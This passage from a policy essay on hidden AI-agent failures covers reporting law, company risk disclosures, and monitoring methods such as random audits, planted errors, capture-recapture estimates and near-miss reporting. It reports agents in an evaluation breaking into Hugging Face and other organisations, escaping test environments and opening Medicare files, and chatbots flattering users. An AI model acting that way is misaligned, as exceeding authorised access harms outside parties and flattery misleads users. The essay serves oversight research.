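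A quieter case from the same company is a more revealing comparison. In May 2026 autonomous agents hijacked a German website, but the public learned of it only around September, when Reuters connected the incident to OpenAI, Mission Local reports. In those months it led to no hearings or pact, although it seems to have been a similar kind of failure. The July incident became public because Hugging Face noticed the attack on itself and disclosed it. This is one pair of cases, and the German incident may have been less serious, but it shows how much of the response depended on a victim who could detect the harm and chose to report it.

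### Why the law did not apply

The public learned about the break-in because the two companies chose to announce it. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Three of SB 53's four categories require physical injury or catastrophic harm, so only the one about deception could have applied. KQED states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and the law's wording supports them because the exclusion covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill and, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, did not mean the agents to attack a real company. They think it would be harder to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, or that the incident demonstrated a materially greater risk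 of catastrophe.

They also point out a circularity in SB 53. Officials often cannot know whether a model deceived its developer until they have the details, which a reporting law is meant to provide. But under SB 53, a developer does not have to report until it decides that its model was deceptive and dangerous.

California's existing law missed the most publicised AI failure of the year, so it was clearly not a product of excessive attention to visible failures. The proposed amendments are a better test of whether such attention is shaping regulation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. This closely describes what happened to Hugging Face.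 The requirement would also have covered the agent that opened files on Australia's Medicare portal, if that agent was in training or testing, but it would not cover an agent that makes mistakes in files it is allowed to open.

This might be displacement in lawmaking, since a legislature that reopens its AI law because of a break-in is likely to write rules about break-ins. But OpenAI's proposal is one company's request. To establish displacement, we would need a bill on quiet errors that was set aside as a result, and none appears in the accounts of the debate.

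All this attention also produced less information than might be expected. METR and Redwood Research could investigate only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the report but said it left open what OpenAI had known and when. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any developer was complying with SB 53.

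### Did laboratories neglect quiet harm?

In the months after the attack on Hugging Face, laboratories looked harder for at least one kind of quiet failure. OpenAI searched old agent runs and had found the Medicare incident by August 12, three weeks after it admitted the attack. Anthropic searched its records too, and in July it also disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The order of events suggests that one visible failure led companies to discover or disclose several quiet ones, rather than drawing their attention away from them.

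These searches were for agents that had gained unauthorised access, so they would not find an agent that misapplies a tariff while using its employer's own password. Engineers who spent August strengthening test environments may also have put off other safety work. Laboratories do not publish how many people work on each problem, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened.

Some research on quiet harm began without any scandal. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested five AI assistants and found that all of them tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that sorts conversations into topics so that staff can look for patterns of misuse without reading individual chats. That year OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short factual questions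 that it had deliberately chosen to be hard. Its own GPT-4o model got fewer than half of them right.

Flattery and factual errors are good examples of quiet failure, because a user who receives a pleasant or plausible answer has no reason to complain. The companies published unflattering results about their own products before anyone forced them to. But most of this research covers what chatbots say in conversation, and an error rate on trivia questions gives little idea of how often an agent corrupts a ledger.

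Companies also do not always act on problems that researchers have measured. In April 2025, about a year and a half after the paper on flattery, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because users found it absurdly flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the tests it used to decide whether to release a model included none specifically for flattery. Researchers already knew about the problem, but OpenAI made addressing it a condition of release only after the public embarrassment.

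Lawsuits and other outside pressure have preceded other changes. OpenAI published the figures behind the estimate of 4 million poor chatbot responses in October 2025, two months after the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company. Meta shut down Facebook's face-recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI, after outside pressure. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes the Meta and Snap cases and attributes such changes to regulators, courts and the press.

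Public cases overstate the share of fixes that follow outside pressure, because when a laboratory finds a problem in testing and fixes it before release, journalists and courts have nothing to report. The cases do show that a quiet harm can go unfixed for a long time if no one draws public attention to it.

### What companies tell investors

Allmendinger and colleagues tested companies' attention to AI risks on a much larger scale. Publicly traded American companies must describe their important risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they can face legal liability if those filings mislead investors. A company that never mentions a type of AI risk in its filings has either overlooked the risk or thinks investors need not care about it.

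The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, mostly using language models, whose labels closely matched a human's on samples. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the event, so they could check whether the company warned of that type of risk before the incident and after it.

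Companies had disclosed the type of risk before the incident in 45% of cases, added it afterwards in 5%, and did neither in the other half. Public incidents therefore seldom caused companies to disclose a new risk. Companies that had already disclosed the risk usually left the passage alone or changed it in ways unrelated to the incident.

The kind of harm made a large difference. The researchers used "system failures" to mean errors, unreliable behaviour and security weaknesses. They used "social system harms" to mean disinformation, surveillance, damage to the news and information people rely on, and concentration of power. Their "representational harms" are mostly discriminatory or toxic content that demeans a group.

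| Kind of harm | Share never disclosed, earlier | Share never disclosed, recently |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–2019) | 19% (2024–2026) |
| Representational harms | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Companies differ in how many risks they disclose, so chance could produce some of this gap. To check, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, a thousand times. If the type of harm made no difference, companies would have warned in advance of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. The actual figures were 62% and 1%.

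This is weaker evidence than it first appears that companies ignore slow, diffuse harms, because social system harms are not the same as quiet failures. A disinformation campaign can be front-page news, and a quiet failure like the billing error would count as a system failure, the group that companies disclose best. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the pattern to money. A person harmed by discrimination can sue, whereas damage to public debate falls on everyone, so no particular person has a claim. Such damage therefore costs the company little, and investors have little reason to care.

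The companies' own record fits an explanation based on what matters to investors better than one based on how striking the harm is. Tesla had warned of the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, and Meta before only 41%. Tesla's business depends on its cars, which may explain the difference without any special attention to crashes. Amazon had the relevant warning in place for only 8 of 150 incidents, even though AI systems at Amazon and Apple had injured workers or failed their users. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident was too small to matter to investors in companies of that size.

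The trend over time is also hard to reconcile with the idea that attention to car crashes crowded out other risks. If it had, disclosure of those risks should have stayed low. Between 2016 and 2019, all 36 system failures whose risk a company had disclosed involved Tesla. Between 2024 and 2026, there were 307 such failures, and only 56 involved Tesla. Disclosure began with cars and spread to software, most of all at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

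The study provides less evidence about the laboratories themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic were not filing with the SEC, so their incidents are missing, even though OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The incidents come mainly from news reports, so failures nobody noticed are missing too. The matching is also loose enough to count a vague sentence about AI errors as a warning. Finally, a company could warn investors about every risk without trying to prevent any harm.

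One finding does bear directly on the billing error. Companies had warned of the risk in 58% of incidents when they supplied the AI system, but in only 24% when they used someone else's, as the utility in the example does. If the same pattern holds for AI agents, the businesses that use agents are less likely than their suppliers to have thought about what could go wrong, even though the errors would be in those businesses' ledgers.

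### What visible failures have taught

One good defense of attention to visible failures is that it can help overseers find quiet ones, because a visible failure can expose a defect that also causes hidden failures. The Atlanta school bus incident led Austin's schools to find 20 violations in their own footage, and several older incidents came to light in the months after the Hugging Face break-in.

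Investigating a visible failure can uncover hidden ones if they resemble it and have left a searchable record. Austin had cameras on its buses, and OpenAI had logs of its agents' runs. This approach does not help find other kinds of failure. Investigations into robotaxis will not reveal a wrong tariff, and an agent's escape from a test environment is weak evidence of how carefully agents read billing rules. The hidden failures found this way may be a small part of all the quiet harm that exists.

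The other reply is that attention to crashes has helped produce some of the best public data on any AI system. Mengesha and colleagues put vehicle crash filings in their strongest class of evidence, in which researchers can read the amount of harm directly from an authoritative source. Without the federal reporting order, nobody could have compared different operators' crashes or estimated whether the crash rate had fallen.

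But the benefit has been limited to vehicles. Five years after the order took effect, a business whose AI agent makes a costly mistake still has no comparable duty to report it, so the public has a far more accurate count of robotaxi crashes than of agent errors such as corrupted accounts.

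## What could correct the imbalance?

Epidemiologists, aviation authorities, drug regulators and workplace inspectors have long had to deal with failures that nobody reports, and they have found ways to detect them or estimate their number. People could adapt most of these methods to AI agents, but few have tried, so most of the evidence on how well they work comes from other fields.

### Rates instead of counts

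The monitoring method that Mengesha and colleagues propose starts with a question that specifies the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. For the hypothetical billing error, the question might be: "Among household accounts whose bills an AI agent calculates, how many does the agent overcharge per calendar year?" Precise wording matters because an analyst who counted bills instead of accounts would get 88,000 errors rather than 8,000.

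The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, and works out whether harm per unit of exposure rose or fell. The two trends together give one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating: urgent attention | Concentrating: targeted measures |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating: close monitoring | Receding: continue as before |

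If the data can't show which way a trend is going, the answer is "unclassifiable".

The categories describe direction but not size. Mengesha and colleagues classified chatbots' poor responses to suicidal users as Mitigating, although they estimated that the number of such responses rose by two-thirds. When they allowed for errors in their inputs, they also found only a 59% probability of Mitigating, compared with 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for Escalating.

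Comparing two periods cancels out a constant bias. If a database records one overcharge in a hundred every year, twice as many entries still means twice as many overcharges. But the share that a source records can change. Mengesha and colleagues looked at Verizon's annual reports on data breaches, in which breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 in a year while those in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They thought the fall probably came from chance and from changes in who supplied data to Verizon. They left AI-enabled attacks on large financial organisations unclassified.

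Abraham and colleagues tried to correct incident counts for media attention and for reporting delays, which averaged 170 days for automated vehicles. They concluded that statistical models could not determine the risk without human judgement. They suggested that panels of experts use the models' results to declare what phase a type of incident has reached, as health agencies do in an epidemic. Such declarations can themselves create publicity. Four days after a blog post by the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model", the Guardian published a story about fraud "on an industrial scale" and described the post as a study.

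The missing figure for AI agents is exposure, so developers would have to publish how many tasks their agents do each month. They would need to break this down by kind of work and by what the agents have permission to change, because a million payments create more opportunities for harm than a million email summaries. Developers would also need a common definition of a task, because a company could halve its error rate by splitting every task in two. Counts of consequential actions, such as payments made and records changed, would be harder to manipulate.

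Developers may not have all of this information. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One paper they quote points out that developers do not know how people use their models unless the businesses that deploy the models tell them. The utility would therefore have to count its agent's bills itself.

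Companies may also regard the number of tasks as a trade secret. Since the four categories depend only on change, a company could instead publish how much that number had grown, for example that its agents calculated 3.3 times as many bills as the year before. Outsiders could then tell whether known errors had grown faster than use, but not how common errors were.

### Random audits

Calculating a failure rate also requires a count of failures, and complaints leave out harms that nobody notices. An auditor can instead check a random sample of completed tasks, which is a form of police-patrol oversight.

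Random checks work well for an error that repeats. If the utility had 400,000 accounts, the 8,000 with wrong bills would be 2% of the total. A clerk who recalculated 149 randomly chosen bills in the first month would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong bill. At ten minutes a bill, that is about 25 hours of work. Correcting the error then would have limited the overcharge to $12,000 instead of $132,000.

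Auditors need far larger samples to detect rare errors. If they find no failures in 3,000 tasks, the zero-event bound still allows a failure rate of 0.1%, or 10,000 failures in 10 million tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking research that AI systems produce, calculates that 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail an audit. By the same formula, it would take 459 audits if 1% of the work would fail, and about 4,600 if 0.1% would.

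The proposal therefore recommends that auditors also look for signs of risk, such as work that no human seems to have reviewed. They should find more failures per hour this way. But auditors who look only where they expect trouble cannot calculate an overall failure rate, and may keep finding only the kinds of failure they already worry about. The proposal therefore keeps some audits random so that auditors can track trends.

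Agents can also do the same task differently each time. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports damage in 4 of 32 runs of one office task, although all 32 runs counted as passes. At that rate, a single run would show no damage seven times out of eight, and a set of eight runs would show none about a third of the time. Several other tasks showed no damage in eight runs, but the paper calculates that the true rate for each could be as high as 37%.

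*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) points out that random sampling cannot put an upper limit on the expected harm from failures if an event too rare to appear in the sample could do unlimited harm. Limiting what an agent can do without approval, for example by setting a maximum payment, protects against such rare failures better than checking more tasks.

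### Planted errors

The zero-event bound assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. An auditor can test this by planting known errors in the sample. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, they probably catch about 60% of the real ones. If they also find 12 real errors, the sample probably contains about 20.

Reviewers can miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and 55% of the largest ones. They also rejected 10% of the correct ratings.

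If auditors of agent logs did no better, a sample of 3,000 tasks with no confirmed failures would rule out only failure rates above about 0.23%, or 23,000 failures in 10 million tasks. The auditors would also wrongly flag about 300 tasks, which someone would have to recheck.

AI reviewers could make audits cheaper. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested a range of AI systems on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93, so a company might catch more errors with several different reviewers than with the best one alone. The study did not measure false alarms, which would probably increase with each added reviewer.

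The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting something from a paper. This weakness is worrying because omissions are common in the work of real AI systems. *One note in three* (2026) describes earlier audits of AI scribes, which write up medical consultations. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in those audits. The reviewers applied their own standards, so it is unclear how much of that range comes from differences between the scribes.

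A known miss rate also helps correct a count. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In 60 randomly chosen papers, human reviewers confirmed that 263 of the mistakes it flagged were real. If the checker misses real mistakes as often as planted ones, those 60 papers contain about 440 mistakes.

But planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because people can only plant mistakes that somebody has thought of. If so, the true number would be higher than 440. Planting errors in working accounts could also harm customers, so auditors should use copies.

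### Estimating what everyone missed

Comparing two incomplete lists of failures can give a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, attributes a simple version of this method to the mathematician George Pólya. Suppose two people proofread a text independently. If the second finds half of the errors the first found, she probably finds about half of all the errors, so the total should be about twice the number on her list. Statisticians call this capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count wild animals by catching, marking and releasing them.

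Suppose a company learns of 60 agent failures from complaints and 50 from an audit, and 5 are on both lists. It has seen 105 different failures. Only 10% of the failures in the audit had led to complaints, so the 60 complaints may represent about a tenth of the total, or 600. That simple estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, so statisticians often use Chapman's formula instead:

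(60 + 1) × (50 + 1) ÷ (5 + 1) − 1 = 517.5

By this estimate there were about 518 failures, and the company has seen a fifth of them. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a variance formula. With it, the standard error is about 175, so the 95% range is wide, roughly 175 to 860.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out four conditions for the basic method. The total must not change between the two searches, every case must be equally likely to turn up, the searches must be independent, and the lists must be matched without mistakes.

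Two lists of AI failures would often break these conditions, because the same conspicuous failures tend to appear on both. Suppose there are 1,000 failures, 100 conspicuous and 900 quiet. Complaints reveal 50% of the conspicuous ones and 1% of the quiet ones, while an auditor who searches for obvious signs of trouble finds 40% and 1%. The lists contain 59 and 49 failures, with about 20 on both, and Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of about 142. The large overlap makes the lists look much more complete than they are, since together they miss more than 900 failures.

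Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor would probably give far too low a total of AI incidents, because both depend on the news. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses Chapman's formula to estimate how many betting markets two searches had missed. It presents the result as a diagnostic rather than a true total because the searches were not independent.

Failing to match reports of the same failure across the two lists can instead make the estimate too high. If the company in the example recognised only 3 of the 5 failures that were on both lists, its estimate would rise from 518 to 777.

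A random audit solves the independence problem because it selects tasks regardless of whether anyone complained. Doerfler and colleagues use this design to estimate how many breast cancer patients in Atlanta had a recurrence. They combine a list of reported recurrences, which need not be representative, with a review of 200 randomly chosen patients' medical records.

The company could do the same. Suppose it found the 50 failures by auditing a random 1,000 of its 10,000 tasks. The 45 that nobody had complained about should be about a tenth of all such failures, which puts the total at about 450. Adding the 60 complaints gives 510. This is close to the earlier estimate, but the standard error is only about 64 because the company knows what share of its tasks it checked.

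This still assumes that the auditors recognise every failure in their sample, so they would need planted errors as well. Random sampling is also of limited use for rare failures. If 10,000 failures were spread over 10 million tasks, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about three.

### Reporting near misses

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

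The Federal Aviation Administration started a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. NASA removes names and other identifying details. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

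NASA's analysts alert the FAA and others to hazards. Reports have helped correct misleading charts, confusing airport markings and navigation points with similar-sounding names. These fixes are small, and nobody can say how many crashes they prevented.

The reports also cannot show how common a hazard is. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA itself warns against using them to estimate total frequency or a stable trend. Pilots choose whether to report, and they have more reason to do so when they fear a penalty. If reports about one runway double, pilots may be making more mistakes there, or a newsletter may have reminded them to report.

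A similar system for agents could collect the near misses that rarely enter Kumar and colleagues' registry. Engineers who report them would need protection from their employers as well as from regulators, because a company that was promised no fine could still fire them.

Confidential reporting would also do little for the quietest failures. A pilot usually knows when he has nearly hit something, but an agent may nearly send a payment to the wrong account without anyone knowing. Regulators would also have to exclude serious harm from the scheme's protection, as aviation does, or a company could escape punishment by reporting it.

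### Searching records for harm

Drug regulators used to depend mainly on passive reporting, which means learning of harm only when someone notices and reports it. Doctors and patients can tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about suspected side effects, and manufacturers must pass on any they hear about. Passive reporting works best for unusual reactions that follow soon after a dose. If a drug slightly raises the risk of something common, such as a heart attack, doctors may have no reason to suspect the drug. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for more than five years before Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a clinical trial showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes.

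In 2007 Congress told the FDA to add active surveillance, which means looking for harm whether or not anyone has complained. The FDA's Sentinel system searches insurance claims and other health records. The FDA sends a question to the organisations that hold the records. They run the search on their own computers and send back summary figures, so patients' files generally stay where they are.

The blood thinner dabigatran shows why these searches are useful. After the FDA approved the drug in 2010, the agency received many reports of serious bleeding in patients taking it. Doctors already knew that warfarin, the older alternative, caused bleeding, so they may have been less likely to report it. Southworth, Reichman and Unger's *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (2013) used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of the two drugs, and found that bleeding in the gut or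 brain was 1.8 to 2.6 times as common among those taking warfarin.

That search did not fully adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. In 2014 the FDA reported a larger study of Medicare patients, in which those taking dabigatran had fewer strokes, brain bleeds and deaths but more major bleeding in the gut. Robotaxis may pose a similar problem, since people are more likely to report failures of a new technology than those of a familiar one.

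Publicity can greatly increase reports of side effects. In 2007 a manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients in a thyroid medicine sold in New Zealand. Officials received 14 reports of side effects in the 30 years before the change and more than 1,400 in the 18 months after it, according to Faasse, Cundy and Petrie's *Thyroxine* (2009). A later study by Faasse and others found that reports of specific symptoms rose after television coverage mentioned them.

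Official warnings do not always have this effect. Hoffman and colleagues, in *Stimulated Reporting* (2014), compared reports about 100 drugs before and after the FDA issued a safety alert. Reports increased about as often after a real alert as after a randomly dated "sham" one. Analysts should therefore check for a publicity effect before dismissing a rise in reports.

OpenAI and Anthropic practised a kind of active surveillance when they searched their own records after the Hugging Face break-in. A regulator could follow Sentinel's example and ask every utility the same question, such as how many bills calculated by its AI agents did not match the customer's contract. The utilities would report totals without sharing their customers' accounts.

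This would be harder than searching health records, because medical billing uses standard codes and agent logs have no common format. Rao and colleagues found that companies often have logs scattered across systems and lack reliable answers to check outputs against. Billing is one of the easier cases, since a contract states the right price. There may be no similar reference for checking an agent that gives business advice.

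### Deciding in advance what to inspect

Regulators and legislators can also set some priorities before the next dramatic event. US law requires at least four full inspections of every underground mine each year, even if no miner complains.

There is good evidence that inspections of this kind can prevent harm. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with similar workplaces it had not inspected. Relative to the uninspected workplaces, injuries fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%.

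But random inspection may not be the best use of inspectors' time. The same three researchers estimated in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) that the federal workplace safety agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect. They could estimate this only because the agency had chosen some workplaces at random. Nobody has comparable data on AI agents, so inspectors would have to start with random checks and use the results to decide where to look next.

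A fixed schedule also makes it harder to respond to an emergency. If an agent attacks another company, a regulator will want to move people to the case. The regulator could protect part of its budget for scheduled work and leave the rest flexible, but any split would be a guess until inspectors know what each kind of work prevents.

Published rankings of risks can show when an agency's work no longer matches its own view of what matters. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), the study that found Americans most worried about hazardous waste, about 75 EPA officials and experts ranked 31 environmental problems. They found that the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the experts' estimates of risk. The ranking could not change the priorities on its own, because Congress had written many of them into law.

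For AI, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Striking events can also sway experts, especially where there is little data. A useful ranking would state its value judgements so that people could disagree with them.

Another option is to notify people when an automated system makes a decision about them, so that they can check it. American consumers can see their credit reports and dispute mistakes. For its *Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003* (2012), the Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people examine theirs. Of these, 21% got at least one report corrected, and about 5% had an error serious enough to affect the terms of a loan. But the participants had help from researchers, and most people would not check so carefully.

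A notice must also reach people and contain enough information for them to find and challenge a mistake. The notices in the Robodebt and MiDAS cases often failed to do this. In the billing example, a notice reading "AI helped to calculate this bill" would give customers very little information, while "Your tariff changed from A to B on March 1" would let some of them spot the error, even if most ignored a difference of $1.50.

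### What has been tried on AI agents

Companies have tried some of these remedies on agents, but mostly inside laboratories or on their own records.

| Remedy | Use on AI agents so far |
|---|---|
| Rates based on exposure | Applied to robotaxis and chatbots; task counts for agents are missing |
| Random audits | Recommended to companies; no published audit of ordinary work across several companies |
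| Planted errors | Used to test reviewers of papers and ratings, but apparently not reviewers of agents' working logs |
| Capture-recapture | No published estimate for agent failures |
| Confidential near-miss reports | No national system |
| Active surveillance | OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own records for unauthorised access |
| Scheduled inspections | No known programme for agents |
| Notice to affected people | Required by the EU's AI Act for some high-risk uses, but postponed along with the rules for those systems |

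The entry for random audits is the least certain, because companies may do them without publishing the results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises companies to have experts regularly inspect samples of the steps their agents take, but it doesn't show how many failures these inspections would find.

### Privacy, cost and too many reports

Audits need detailed logs, which may contain medical letters, salaries or private messages. Rao and colleagues cite legal limits on sharing such logs without consent. They also warn that times and descriptions of activity can identify a person even without a name. Deleting logs quickly helps protect privacy, but it also prevents auditors from checking them later.

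A company could keep full logs of a random 1% of tasks for two years and delete the rest sooner. For the billing error, that would preserve the logs of about 880 of the 88,000 wrong bills, plenty to work out what happened. But the log of a single rare failure would have a 99% chance of being deleted early, so the company could also keep full logs of all actions that might do serious damage, such as large payments.

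Auditors could protect trade secrets by inspecting logs on the company's premises and publishing only totals. But an auditor who depends on the company for access may accept limits on what to examine, as METR and Redwood Research did with OpenAI. A legal right of access would make it easier for auditors to refuse such limits.

The cost of an audit depends mainly on how long each task takes to check. At 20 minutes each, checking 3,000 tasks would take 1,000 hours, or $60,000 at $60 an hour. That is little for a large developer but a lot for a small business. Tasks with hundreds of steps would take much longer to check. Participants in NIST's workshops said that companies have little incentive to build monitoring tools if customers will not pay for them. Small businesses that use the same agent could share the cost by pooling a random sample of their tasks. They might also discover that one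 fault caused mistakes in all of their accounts.

If companies had to report every error, regulators could not read all the reports. The middle estimate of agents' hidden harm implied 10 million harmful errors a year. At ten minutes per report, reading them all would take about 900 people working full time. Most of the reports would describe losses of a few dollars, and a serious new fault could go unnoticed among them.

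NHTSA already uses different deadlines for serious and minor robotaxi crashes. A regulator of AI agents could go further and ask for monthly totals of small errors, with a full report only when an error was serious, new or repeated across many accounts. The threshold should depend on the total loss from the same fault, because a rule that exempted every loss below $100 would exempt the billing error, whose losses added up to $132,000.
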